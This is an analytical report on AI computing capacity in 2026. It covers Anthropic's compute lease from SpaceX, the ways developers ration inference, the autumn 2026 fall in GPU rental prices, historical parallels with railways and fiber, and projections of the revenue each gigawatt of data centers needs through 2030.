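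SpaceX could deliver so quickly because the chips were already running. Musk said he was willing to lease the site because SpaceXAI had moved its training to a newer one, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The chips SpaceXAI had used for training thus became inference chips for Anthropic. Anthropic's other large deals were much slower. Amazon was to supply nearly one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by the end of 2026, and capacity from Google and Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027.

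Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports, citing the news site The Information, that Anthropic's total capacity was 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026. Colossus 1 equaled about a fifth of the 2025 total. According to Semafor's *What's behind Anthropic's $65B raise?*, the rental cost $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's entire computing bill had averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of the year.

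The lease eased the limits but did not end the shortage. Anthropic used roughly $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, which helped push its computing costs from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Its operating margin, adjusted to exclude stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term capacity, since it reported $5.03 billion of quarterly revenue from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

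In November, Anthropic told investors it expected to use even more short-term capacity in the near term, The Tribune reports. That dependence is risky because SpaceX, too, can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could lose part of the capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Some of the capacity meant to replace it still depends on other companies finding money, sites or permits.

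### Other ways to ration computing power

Companies that rent out chips responded to scarcity by raising prices. In late 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. AI developers were more cautious about raising prices because customers could move to a rival. The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per token fell from March 2026 onward, even though Anthropic was turning away business. Developers relied more on usage limits, which are less visible than price increases but also drive some customers away.

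A developer can also drop or postpone products. By April 2026, OpenAI had cancelled its video generator, Sora, partly to free computing power for programming and business products based on a new model code-named Spud. OpenAI's API was processing 15 billion tokens a minute in late March, up from 6 billion in October 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was giving up some projects because it lacked capacity.

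Restricted release works similarly, by giving a new model or feature to fewer people at first. When image generation overloaded ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI postponed other new features and borrowed chips from its researchers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists delaying new customers as one of Anthropic's options in a shortage. Developers also sometimes restrict models for safety reasons, so a limited launch doesn't prove that chips are scarce.

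Smaller models let the same chips serve more requests. Some of Ramp's customers moved to cheaper models in August and September 2026 to save money, which also freed computing power. During a shortage, a developer could free computing power by automatically sending simple requests to a smaller model.

Usage limits, higher prices and restricted releases mainly affect who gets to use the existing capacity. Smaller models increase the number of copies running, though each may be less able. Moving chips from research to serving customers also allows more copies to serve them, but it slows progress on the next model. Renting chips from another company gives one developer more copies but doesn't increase the world's fleet unless those chips would otherwise have been idle.

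### A worked example

Suppose that a fleet can run one million copies of an old model. A better model appears, and each copy of it needs five times as much computing power. After release, engineers double the model's efficiency every six months, meaning that each copy needs half as much computing power as before, while the fleet's total computing power doubles every year. If the whole fleet runs the new model, the number of copies after t years is

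N = 200,000 × 2^t × 4^t = 200,000 × 8^t

The factor 2^t comes from new chips and 4^t from better efficiency. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the new model needed no more computing power than the old one.

| Time after release | Size of fleet | Copies per unit of computing power | Copies if the new model needs five times the computing power | Copies if it needs the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
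| At release | 1 | 1 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 566,000 | 2.8 million |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 1.6 million | 8 million |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 12.8 million | 64 million |

The second and third columns are multiples of their values at release.

The costly model reaches one million copies after a little more than nine months. Efficiency gains alone would get it there in about 14 months, and new chips alone would take 28 months. The delay in building chips therefore matters less if engineers can quickly make a new model more efficient. The assumed pace of efficiency improvement is fast, however. If efficiency doubled only once a year, reaching one million copies would take about 14 months, even with the fleet growing as assumed.

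New orders prompted by the release would hardly affect the first year, because companies had already ordered the chips that double the fleet in that time. If strong demand for the model led buyers to quadruple the fleet in the second year instead of doubling it, there would be 25.6 million copies at 24 months rather than 12.8 million, but the figures for the first 12 months would stay the same.

A developer may not want to run the new model on every chip. Each new copy replaces five old ones, so the switch is worthwhile only for tasks where one new copy is worth more than five old ones. If the developer gave half the fleet to each model, it could run 500,000 old copies and 100,000 new ones at release.

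The example also assumes that the developer has no computing power it could move to inference from other uses. Suppose instead that the million old copies were only those serving paying customers, and that the developer divided its computing power as Anthropic did in early 2026. By stopping everything else, it could use up to 3.7 times as much computing power for inference, enough to run about 740,000 copies of the costly model within days or weeks. This would halt research, including much of the work that makes the model cheaper.

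### Costly and cheap advances

For a very expensive model, the delay supports the argument that demand limits the number of copies. The developer has to choose which customers to serve, and can run many copies only as engineers make the model cheaper or new chips arrive. Users and researchers can study how the model behaves while copies are still relatively scarce.

There is no such interval when the better model needs no more computing power than the old one, because the developer can replace a million old copies with a million new ones almost at once. If the new model needs half as much, the developer can run two million copies. The developer can do this only on chips to which it can send the model's weights, but anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model.

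This weakens the inference from a large fleet to an economy with AI embedded in it. Companies would have built the fleet to meet demand for the old model, so its size would reflect how widely people used the old abilities. Firms would have had no time to adapt to the new ones. Many firms have yet to catch up with even the current models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). The businesses its author works with mostly use AI for basic tasks that older models could already do, and run only a handful of agents, though this is one person's experience rather than a survey.

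Two of Anthropic's releases in September 2026 were closer to the cheap case. Besides the 40% saving per task with Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware says the company reports that typical work costs about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, again partly because of better efficiency. If the computing power needed per task fell as much as the cost, the same chips could do about 67% more tasks with Opus 5.5 and 33% more with Fable 5.1.

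These are the company's own figures, and they cover updates to existing model lines, which developers have good reason to make cheaper. A larger jump in ability may be different. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects Gemini's next leap to depend on building much larger models. OpenAI dropped Sora partly to make room for products based on Spud, which suggests that new models can strain a fleet. Neither case shows how much computing power each copy needs.

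Anthropic's shortage in early 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because even a model that is cheap to run can overload a fleet if enough people want it. Over the year to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its cost of serving customers, so it was evidently not using more and more computing power to earn each dollar. But higher prices and busier chips could explain part of that difference, which makes the difference weak evidence about the cost per copy.

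Advances within a model line therefore seem to be mostly cheap, but the few cases available don't show whether the largest jumps are costly. A developer could also make a large jump in two stages, first offering an expensive model to a limited number of users and then running a cheaper version across the fleet. The length of the first stage would then depend mainly on how quickly engineers could cut the cost of running the model, since chips ordered on release day might not arrive until after the cheaper version.

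## What happens when AI revenue disappoints

When disappointing revenue leads companies to buy fewer chips, the effect on the fleet depends on how deeply they cut and how many old chips they retire. If F is the fleet at the start of a year, d the share of it that owners retire during the year, and A the number of chips they add, the fleet at the end of the year is

F × (1 − d) + A

If the owners of a 100-unit fleet retire 20 units and add 80 in a year, the fleet grows by 60%, to 160. If they halve their purchases to 40, it still grows by 20%. The table extends the example, assuming that owners retire 20% of the fleet every year and keep their purchases at the new level.

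| Cut in purchases | Units added each year | Fleet after one year | Fleet after two years | Level the fleet approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 160 | 208 | 400 |
| Half | 40 | 120 | 136 | 200 |
| Three quarters | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 0 | 80 | 64 | 0 |

The final level is A/d, the size at which retirements equal purchases. A lasting cut of half would therefore still let this fleet double.

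Buyers would have to cut purchases by three quarters to stop growth at once. The faster a fleet has been growing, the deeper the cut has to be. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if owners retire 20% of it each year, buyers would have to cut purchases by 92% to stop its growth.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

Between October and early December 2026, many investors lost confidence that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on it. AI revenue was still growing, so this period tested the effects of disappointed expectations, not of falling sales.

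In mid-October, the bank Barclays downgraded the computer makers Dell, HPE and NetApp. In *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*, Kobie (2026) reports that Dell's shares fell 11% in a day and that the slide spread to Oracle, down 9%, and CoreWeave, down 15%. Barclays estimated that businesses spent only 5% of their IT budgets on AI. It attributed the computer makers' strong sales to expensive memory chips rather than to a wave of AI adoption.

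*The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a 6 November CNBC report that Microsoft had chosen not to renew a deal with Oracle and was reducing its number of neocloud suppliers. According to ServerNews, the deal dated from 2023 and covered Nvidia hardware that is now outdated. Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds had meanwhile risen from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year. Microsoft was therefore replacing old capacity and choosing suppliers more carefully, while renting more overall.

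On 17 November, Nvidia reduced its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds securing funding for the equipment. In remarks reported after those results, Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers were planning their production around the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If three chipmakers each expect to win the same order, they prepare to make three times as many chips as the customer will buy. But Altman expected demand for computing power to grow, and supply was still short at the time, according to Fakti.bg. His warning was about possible future production and is not evidence that existing chips were idle.

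By 25 November, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had reached almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A bond's yield is the yearly return for somebody who buys it at today's price and holds it until the company repays it. The yield rises when the price falls, so the increase did not change what CoreWeave owed on its existing bonds, but it would make new borrowing more expensive. If chips last five years, increasing the required return from 10% to 18% raises the yearly capital charge on $100 billion of chips from about $26 billion to $32 billion.

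CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter. Another neocloud, Nscale, increased its debt from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. Even so, lenders were still willing to lend to a neocloud with a reliable customer. Waters notes that banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta.

A collapse of the neoclouds would slow the fleet's growth without stopping it. The five largest hyperscalers have 71% of the world's AI computing power. If they also make 71% of purchases and everyone else stops buying, additions in the 100-unit example fall from 80 to 57, and the fleet grows by 37% instead of 60%.

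### Falling rents and unsold servers

Chip rents, a more direct sign of demand than share prices, also fell in November. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). The new price was close to what large customers already paid.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarizes that report, adds that 59% of participants at one event for trading GPU contracts wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The table combines these reports with price indices from two data providers, Ornn and Liquid Compute. Most of the Ornn figures come from Parekh, and the Liquid Compute figures come from newmoney's *Τα data centers της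 Ασίας στρέφονται στην αμερικανική αγορά*. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, and the H200 is older.

| What was for rent | Period | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| B300, Ornn index | From mid-October to late November | −24% |
| B300, Liquid Compute index | From late October to late November | −7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour |
| B200, Ornn index | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% |
| H200, Ornn index | From early to late November | −16% |
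| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters, asking price | Late November | −20% to −35%, from $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour |
| Nvidia's most advanced server chips on multi-year leases, one executive's estimate | Recent weeks to late November | −30% to −40% |

The two indices differ widely on the B300, partly because they cover different periods. They also miss much of the market, since companies rent most capacity under private long-term contracts. The steepest falls in the table come from one seller's asking prices and one executive's estimate, which are weaker evidence than prices from completed deals.

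Some AI companies had rented more servers than they needed. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, The Information cites brokers who described startups quietly looking for other companies to take their servers. One well-known startup was doing this even though its main AI business earned tens of millions of dollars a month, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力*, which summarizes the article. Another broker had always expected developers to rent out their clusters between training runs. Resale can therefore be a sign that a company rented too much or that it is making better use of the same chips. In both cases, the total number of servers stays the same and capacity becomes cheaper for other companies.

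### Anthropic and SpaceX

Reports conflict on whether Anthropic returned capacity to SpaceX or took more. Parekh writes that Anthropic "handed back a batch of older chips", while World Journal reports that it had recently taken surplus capacity from SpaceX, presumably at a good price.

The dates explain most of this conflict. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic still expected SpaceX to finish delivering the contracted capacity in December, which would raise its payments to about $3.1 billion a month. It was therefore taking on capacity that autumn. The reported return concerns 2027. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic does not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to other tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. At Ornn's market price of $6.53, the cluster would cost about $240 million a month, or 8% of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX,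 so giving it up would be a small reduction.

Claims about the rest of the contract are less reliable. According to a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated on X, the SpaceX deal would end by mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this, and there was no report of a cancellation notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk, by contrast, claimed that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out that Anthropic had announced no such order. Musk also had an interest in making SpaceX's capacity look scarce.

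### Evidence that chips were still scarce

Spending on new capacity was still rising as share prices fell. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter and forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the next, according to Asianet Newsable. In November, it announced plans for two computing campuses costing more than $74 billion, as Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* reports.

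Suppliers further up the chain also reported strong orders. AMD's chief executive said demand exceeded supply and forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027. The memory maker Micron had already signed contracts for over 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year. These orders could include the double counting that Altman warned about, so they are better evidence of what buyers planned than of what customers would use.

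Chips were scarce on the rental market as well. On 20 October, Musk told investors that SpaceX had tried to rent chips elsewhere for its own inference, including Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and had found none available. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some startups that rent computing power and resell it as inference were finding it harder to get enough for their customers. In India, GPU rents for AI startups were 20% to 70% higher than a year earlier, according to Mint.

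Musk also claimed that older H100s were renting for more than when they were new. Oracle similarly claimed that customers renewing contracts for four-year-old hardware had paid 20% more than they originally did. These claims may be true of particular contracts, but public prices don't support Musk's as a general rule. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* cites an example from the software company Cast AI, an H100 rental that was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. That price would have had to rise more than eightfold to recover. H100 rents did rise in 2026, from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, according to iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

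A few weeks of lower prices are weak evidence of a lasting glut. November's fall was small compared with the rise before it. B300s still rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, 58% more than the $4.55 they rented for a year earlier. H100 and B200 rents also fell in the first quarter of 2026, to about 23% below their January levels, and then recovered, as iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports. In October 2025, Cast AI predicted a sharp fall in GPU prices, but they mostly rose over the following year.

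By 3 December, the providers of three chip rental indices said prices were relatively stable, according to a TechCrunch report summarized by World Journal. The brokers might therefore be seeing chips held by the wrong companies, rather than too little demand overall. However, the indices rely mostly on data from neoclouds, while hyperscalers own most of the chips.

Musk described a similar split on X, writing that rents were rising for large connected clusters, which are useful for training, and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. This fits SpaceX's price cut for small clusters, but the claim comes from a seller and still needs independent confirmation.

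New chips could also remain profitable at lower rents. SpaceX's finance chief said in October that its new deployments earned back their cost in less than a year. If all its rents fell by 35%, a one-year payback would lengthen to about a year and a half, before any change in running costs, which is still well short of the three to six years owners expect chips to last.

### Causes other than weak demand

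Several events in the autumn of 2026 could have lowered share prices, rents or chip orders even if customers wanted just as much AI as before. Their effects differ enough to tell some of these events apart.

| Cause | Likely effect on rents for existing chips | Likely effect on additions to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want less computing power | Fall | Fall |
| Export rules cut off Chinese tenants | Fall outside China and rise inside it | Small at first |
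| Borrowing becomes more expensive | Little at first, then a rise as fewer chips arrive | Fall |
| Builders finish sites late, or governments pause construction | Rise | Fall, or come later |
| Factories deliver many more chips | Fall | Rise |

On 16 November, the US government closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. Data centers in Singapore, Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia lost Chinese tenants and offered the capacity to American customers. Inside China, rents for B300 servers rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). The price of a server with eight B300s reached about $3 million there, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the US. Falling global demand would not normally raise rents in China, so the rule probably explains part of the drop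 in rents elsewhere.

The rule can hardly explain all of the fall in rents, because Ornn's B300 index began falling in mid-October, a month before the rule, and B200 rents began falling on 8 November. Expected deliveries may have contributed, since the bank JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX was expecting large numbers of Nvidia's next chips, which gave it a reason to fill its older clusters first. Slower growth in customers' spending on tokens would also push rents down. The available prices don't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

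General interest rates explain little of the neoclouds' difficulties. The US government was paying about 4.9% on ten-year debt in late November, 13 percentage points less than the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. Most of that gap reflects the risk that CoreWeave will not repay. That risk depends partly on demand for its chips, but also on how much it has borrowed and whether its sites open on time.

Late construction can leave servers unsold while customers are waiting for capacity. It also kept Microsoft's third-quarter spending below plan. Power equipment could cause further delays. SpaceX wants to power a $24 billion data center in Texas with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which already has about $20 billion of orders to fill (Freedom Bunker, *Bloom Energy Booms On SpaceX’s $24 Billion Data Center Plans*, 2026).

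The Democrats won the US midterm elections in November after a campaign in which many candidates opposed new data centers and some promised to pause construction. Reuters lists a possible slowdown among investors' worries. In early December, these pauses were still promises. A national pause would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress to override his veto, but states and towns could act sooner. A pause would mean fewer chips were added, regardless of customer demand, and would make the chips already running more valuable. World Journal suggests that new limits might also let Anthropic and OpenAI reduce or get out of some of their contracts.

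Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to a woman whose company allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia's shares rose on his return but fell 6% and then 4.6% over two days that week. If the scandal had been the main cause of the sell-off, the recovery should have lasted longer. Investors' doubts also went well beyond Nvidia. A fund that invests in neoclouds had lost about half its value since January, according to newmoney's *Sell-off στο AI cloud*.

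### Railways and optical fiber

Infrastructure can keep growing after a financing boom ends, as American railroads did in the 1870s. Railroad companies built more than 5,000 miles of line a year in 1871 and 1872. After the financial panic of 1873, construction fell to less than 2,000 miles in 1875, and 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt. The network still grew from about 66,000 miles at the end of 1872 to about 74,000 three years later, and to about 93,000 by 1880. Bankrupt railroads usually kept running trains under court supervision or a new owner. Companies abandoned little of the network, so almost any construction made it larger.

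In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. By some estimates, less than 5% of the fiber was in use in 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt that July with $107 billion of assets, then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, had filed for bankruptcy in January with more than $20 billion of assets. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply and still make a profit, and internet companies used that capacity for years afterward.

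Demand eventually caught up with both networks, but after many of the original investors had lost their money. An AI slump could cause similar losses for neoclouds and their lenders while the chips stayed in use. New owners with less debt could then rent out the chips for less.

### Why surplus chips would not last as long

Maintained rails and buried fiber last for decades, and owners can often raise the fiber's capacity by replacing only the equipment at each end. Chips wear out or become outdated within years. If owners retire 20% of their remaining chips each year and buy none, 33% of the fleet remains after five years and 11% after ten. If demand took a decade to recover, most of the fiber would still be in the ground, but few of the chips would still be running.

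Competition from newer chips can lead an owner to retire an old chip before it breaks. If electricity is scarce, the old chip takes power that a newer one could use to do more work, so the owner has a reason to replace it if newer chips are available and affordable.

Strong demand kept old chips valuable in 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz compared rents with a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule, in which a $30,000 chip loses $5,000 in value each year. Rents for every Nvidia model it tracked were between 9% and 143% higher than this schedule implied, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. iXBT gives the same two numbers as increases since January, probably by mistake. Chips were scarce for much of the year, so these rents are weak evidence of what old chips would be worth in a glut.

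A crash could therefore leave a large stock of cheap chips, but only for a few years. During that time, people could run many copies of AI models for purposes that would not have justified buying the chips new. The buildings and power connections would last longer. If demand recovered after the old chips were gone, companies could put new ones in the existing sites and rebuild the fleet faster than they first built it.

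## High and low projections of AI capacity to 2030

Forecasters agree that AI spending will rise in 2027, because companies have already ordered much of the hardware. Their projections differ for 2028 to 2030, when revenue will have to cover the cost of what companies are building now.

### Plans for more spending

TrendForce, which sells market forecasts to the electronics industry, expects nine large cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Five are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). TrendForce puts their 2026 spending at $957 billion, about twice the 2025 level. Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) reports a lower 2027 figure of $1.2 trillion from S&P Global's Visible Alpha,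 which compiles stock analysts' estimates, but that figure may cover different companies.

Capacity will grow more slowly than these dollar figures if prices keep rising. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, so the average price per server would rise by about 40%. The increase comes partly from more powerful machines and partly from shortages, especially of memory.

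The companies' own guidance for 2027 spending is vague. Alphabet's finance chief gave no figure in October, though some reports say the company guided to more than $300 billion. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* quotes her as saying that spending would "increase significantly in 2027", with details to follow next quarter, and CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* gives the same account. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, so $300 billion would be an increase of about half. That is possible, but the figure is better treated as an outside estimate than as a company forecast.

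Amazon also promises to spend "significantly" more than this year's $220 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks its cloud business could pass $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years, up from $184 billion now. That would take growth of 40% a year over five years, or 18% a year over ten.

Meta gives no guidance beyond 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). In July, analysts expected it to spend $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and $265 billion in 2028, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). Oracle, the exception to the upward trend, expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it plans to pay for growth without outside money, udn reports. By then it expects to have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity.

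OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing power by 2030 and to have 30 gigawatts by then, according to figures Parekh relays from The Information and from OpenAI's statements to investors. Parekh puts the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centers at $50 billion or more, so 30 gigawatts would cost at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI can plan to spend half as much because it rents most of its capacity, which leaves its suppliers to recover the rest of their money after 2030. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a reason to show investors an ambitious plan.

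Nvidia has an even more direct interest, because it sells the chips. In August 2025, its managers forecast $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. If that was a five-year total, the nine cloud companies will have spent most of it by the end of 2027. Nvidia later described the same sum as yearly spending.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, projected that the world would have computing power equivalent to about 100 million H100s by December 2027, ten times as much as in March 2025. It based this on assumptions about chip production and how fast chips would improve. If computing power instead grew 3.3-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI measured, it would reach the equivalent of about 160 million H100s by the same date. Neither method tests whether customers will pay for the chips.

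### Forecasts of a glut

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* that the present shortage is temporary and that the industry will build more than customers need, as railroad and internet companies did. He expects the resulting contraction to be large enough to cause a recession. Yet he cites Morgan Stanley estimates in which the shortage first gets worse, with demand of 56 gigawatts against 51 gigawatts of new supply in 2027, and 86 against 68 in 2028. A glut could still follow, because such demand estimates depend partly on developers' own plans.

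theCUBE Research's *Forecasting the AI bubble*, published in August 2026, explains how a shortage can hide overbuilding. A working data center needs accelerators, memory, packaging (the step that joins memory to the processor), networking, power and a finished site. The scarcest of these limits the whole system. When suppliers fix one shortage, the next appears, so companies can go on ordering for years without learning how much capacity customers would use if it were plentiful.

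theCUBE's main case is a delayed reckoning, in which shortages keep the boom going through 2027 or longer. It considers 2028 and 2029 the years of highest risk and 2029 the most likely date for a break, though late power connections could push it into the 2030s. These dates are the analysts' judgment rather than the output of a model. theCUBE would take falling rents together with falling use of the chips as the clearest sign of surplus. Falling rents alone could mean only that computing power had become cheaper and customers were buying more of it.

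Growth could also slow without a crash, because companies can increase spending faster than revenue only while they have spare cash or willing lenders. At the 60% yearly growth that TrendForce expects for 2027, the nine companies' spending would pass $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of the world's current annual output. Some of them have already run out of spare cash. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the year to September (Amazon, 2026). Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports that Meta is raising about $35 billion by selling shares and similar securities and plans to sell up to $60 billion more. Once investors refuse to cover a larger gap, spending can grow only about as fast as revenue, and Oracle's plan looks like an early case of this.

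### The Sequoia and Bain calculations

Investors have been calculating the gap between AI spending and revenue since 2023. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia started with Nvidia's expected yearly sales to data centers, about $150 billion. He doubled this because chips were about half the cost of a data center, and doubled it again because the companies using the data centers needed a gross margin of 50%. This gave $600 billion of required revenue, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion.

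Nvidia's data center revenue has since reached $75.2 billion in one quarter, according to theCUBE Research, or about $300 billion a year. Cahn's method now gives a required revenue of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of about $131 billion in October 2026. Required revenue is therefore about nine times the two companies' run rate, down from well over 100 times, even though the gap in dollars has roughly doubled.

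Cahn's method compares one year's purchases with one year's revenue, although the chips bring in revenue for several years. It also ignores the cost of chips bought in earlier years that are still running. It works better as a rough index of strain than as an estimate of what customers must pay.

In September 2025, Bain estimated that by 2030 the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue to fund the computing power customers would want, and would probably fall $800 billion short. Bain assumed that capital expenditure would be about $500 billion a year by then. The nine cloud companies are already spending nearly twice that in 2026, though some of it is not for AI. The industry's yearly revenue is still far below $2 trillion.

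### How much revenue a gigawatt needs

A single cost per gigawatt makes these projections comparable. Suppose that a gigawatt costs $50 billion, of which 65% goes into servers and networking equipment and the rest into buildings that last 20 years. At a 10% return, the break-even formula gives a yearly capital cost of $9.5 billion if the equipment lasts six years and $15.1 billion if it lasts three. Power and staff add perhaps $1 billion. If companies spend 60% of their revenue on computing, close to Anthropic's recent share, each gigawatt needs

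$10.5 billion / 0.6 = $17.5 billion, to $16.1 billion / 0.6 = $27 billion

of revenue a year. This assumes that suppliers charge only their costs, including the 10% return. Rents were well above that in 2026.

Current AI revenue is about $275 billion a year by a rough calculation. AI-specific cloud services earn about $224 billion a year, of which up to $80 billion may come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting that $80 billion and adding the two developers' own revenue of $131 billion avoids most double counting. The total may still count some sales of Claude through cloud marketplaces twice, and it leaves out advertising revenue that AI helps to earn.

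The fleet at the end of 2026 is about 40 gigawatts. Colossus 1 runs 220,000 GPUs on 300 megawatts, or about 730,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 would use about 20 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the nine companies' 2026 spending would add as much as 19 gigawatts more.

The last two columns of the table compare the revenue each projection requires in 2030 with current revenue. The second row adds Anthropic's 14.8 gigawatts of recent agreements (Parekh) to its existing capacity. The third row assumes that spending stays at $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 and ignores retirements. For Nvidia, the required revenue is the amount at which yearly spending would equal 60% of revenue.

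| Projection | Size in 2030 | Yearly revenue needed | Multiple of present revenue | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | 30 gigawatts | $0.5–0.8 trillion | 10–16 times OpenAI's | 80–100% |
| Anthropic's agreements | About 16 gigawatts | $0.3–0.4 trillion | 3.5–5.4 times Anthropic's | 37–52% |
| Spending stays at TrendForce's 2027 level | About 160 gigawatts | $2.8–4.3 trillion | 10–16 times the industry's | 80–100% |
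| Nvidia's forecast, read as yearly spending | $3–4 trillion a year | $5–6.7 trillion | 18–24 times the industry's | 107–122% |
| Bain's estimate | About $500 billion a year | $2 trillion | 7 times the industry's | 64% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown faster than any of these rates. Their combined run rate more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, but from a small base, and OpenAI's run rate was about the same in November as in September. The table also shows that OpenAI has the more demanding plan and less revenue than Anthropic. Anthropic could meet its requirement even if its growth slowed sharply, as long as it kept its present customers.

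### Three scenarios for revenue

The developers' 2026 growth rate cannot continue until 2030, because their combined revenue would exceed the output of the world economy before the end of the decade. The scenarios below therefore assume slower growth, doubling each year, which is about as fast as Google Cloud grew in the year to September 2026. Each starts from $275 billion at the end of 2026.

The low projection converts gigawatts into H100 equivalents at Colossus 1's ratio of 730,000 per gigawatt. The high projection doubles that ratio, on the assumption that chips in 2030 will do twice as much work for the same power. The cost per H100 equivalent, including the building, is then about $68,000 in the low projection and $34,000 in the high one.

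| Scenario | Revenue at end of 2028 | Revenue at end of 2030 | Fleet this supports in 2030 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps its pace (doubles yearly) | $1.1 trillion | $4.4 trillion | 160–250 gigawatts | 120–370 million |
| Half that pace (50% yearly) | $0.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 50–80 gigawatts | 40–120 million |
| Flat from 2027 | $0.28 trillion | $0.28 trillion | 10–16 gigawatts | 7–23 million |

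In the first row, for example, $275 billion doubles four times to $4.4 trillion, which pays for 251 gigawatts at $17.5 billion per gigawatt or 163 at $27 billion.

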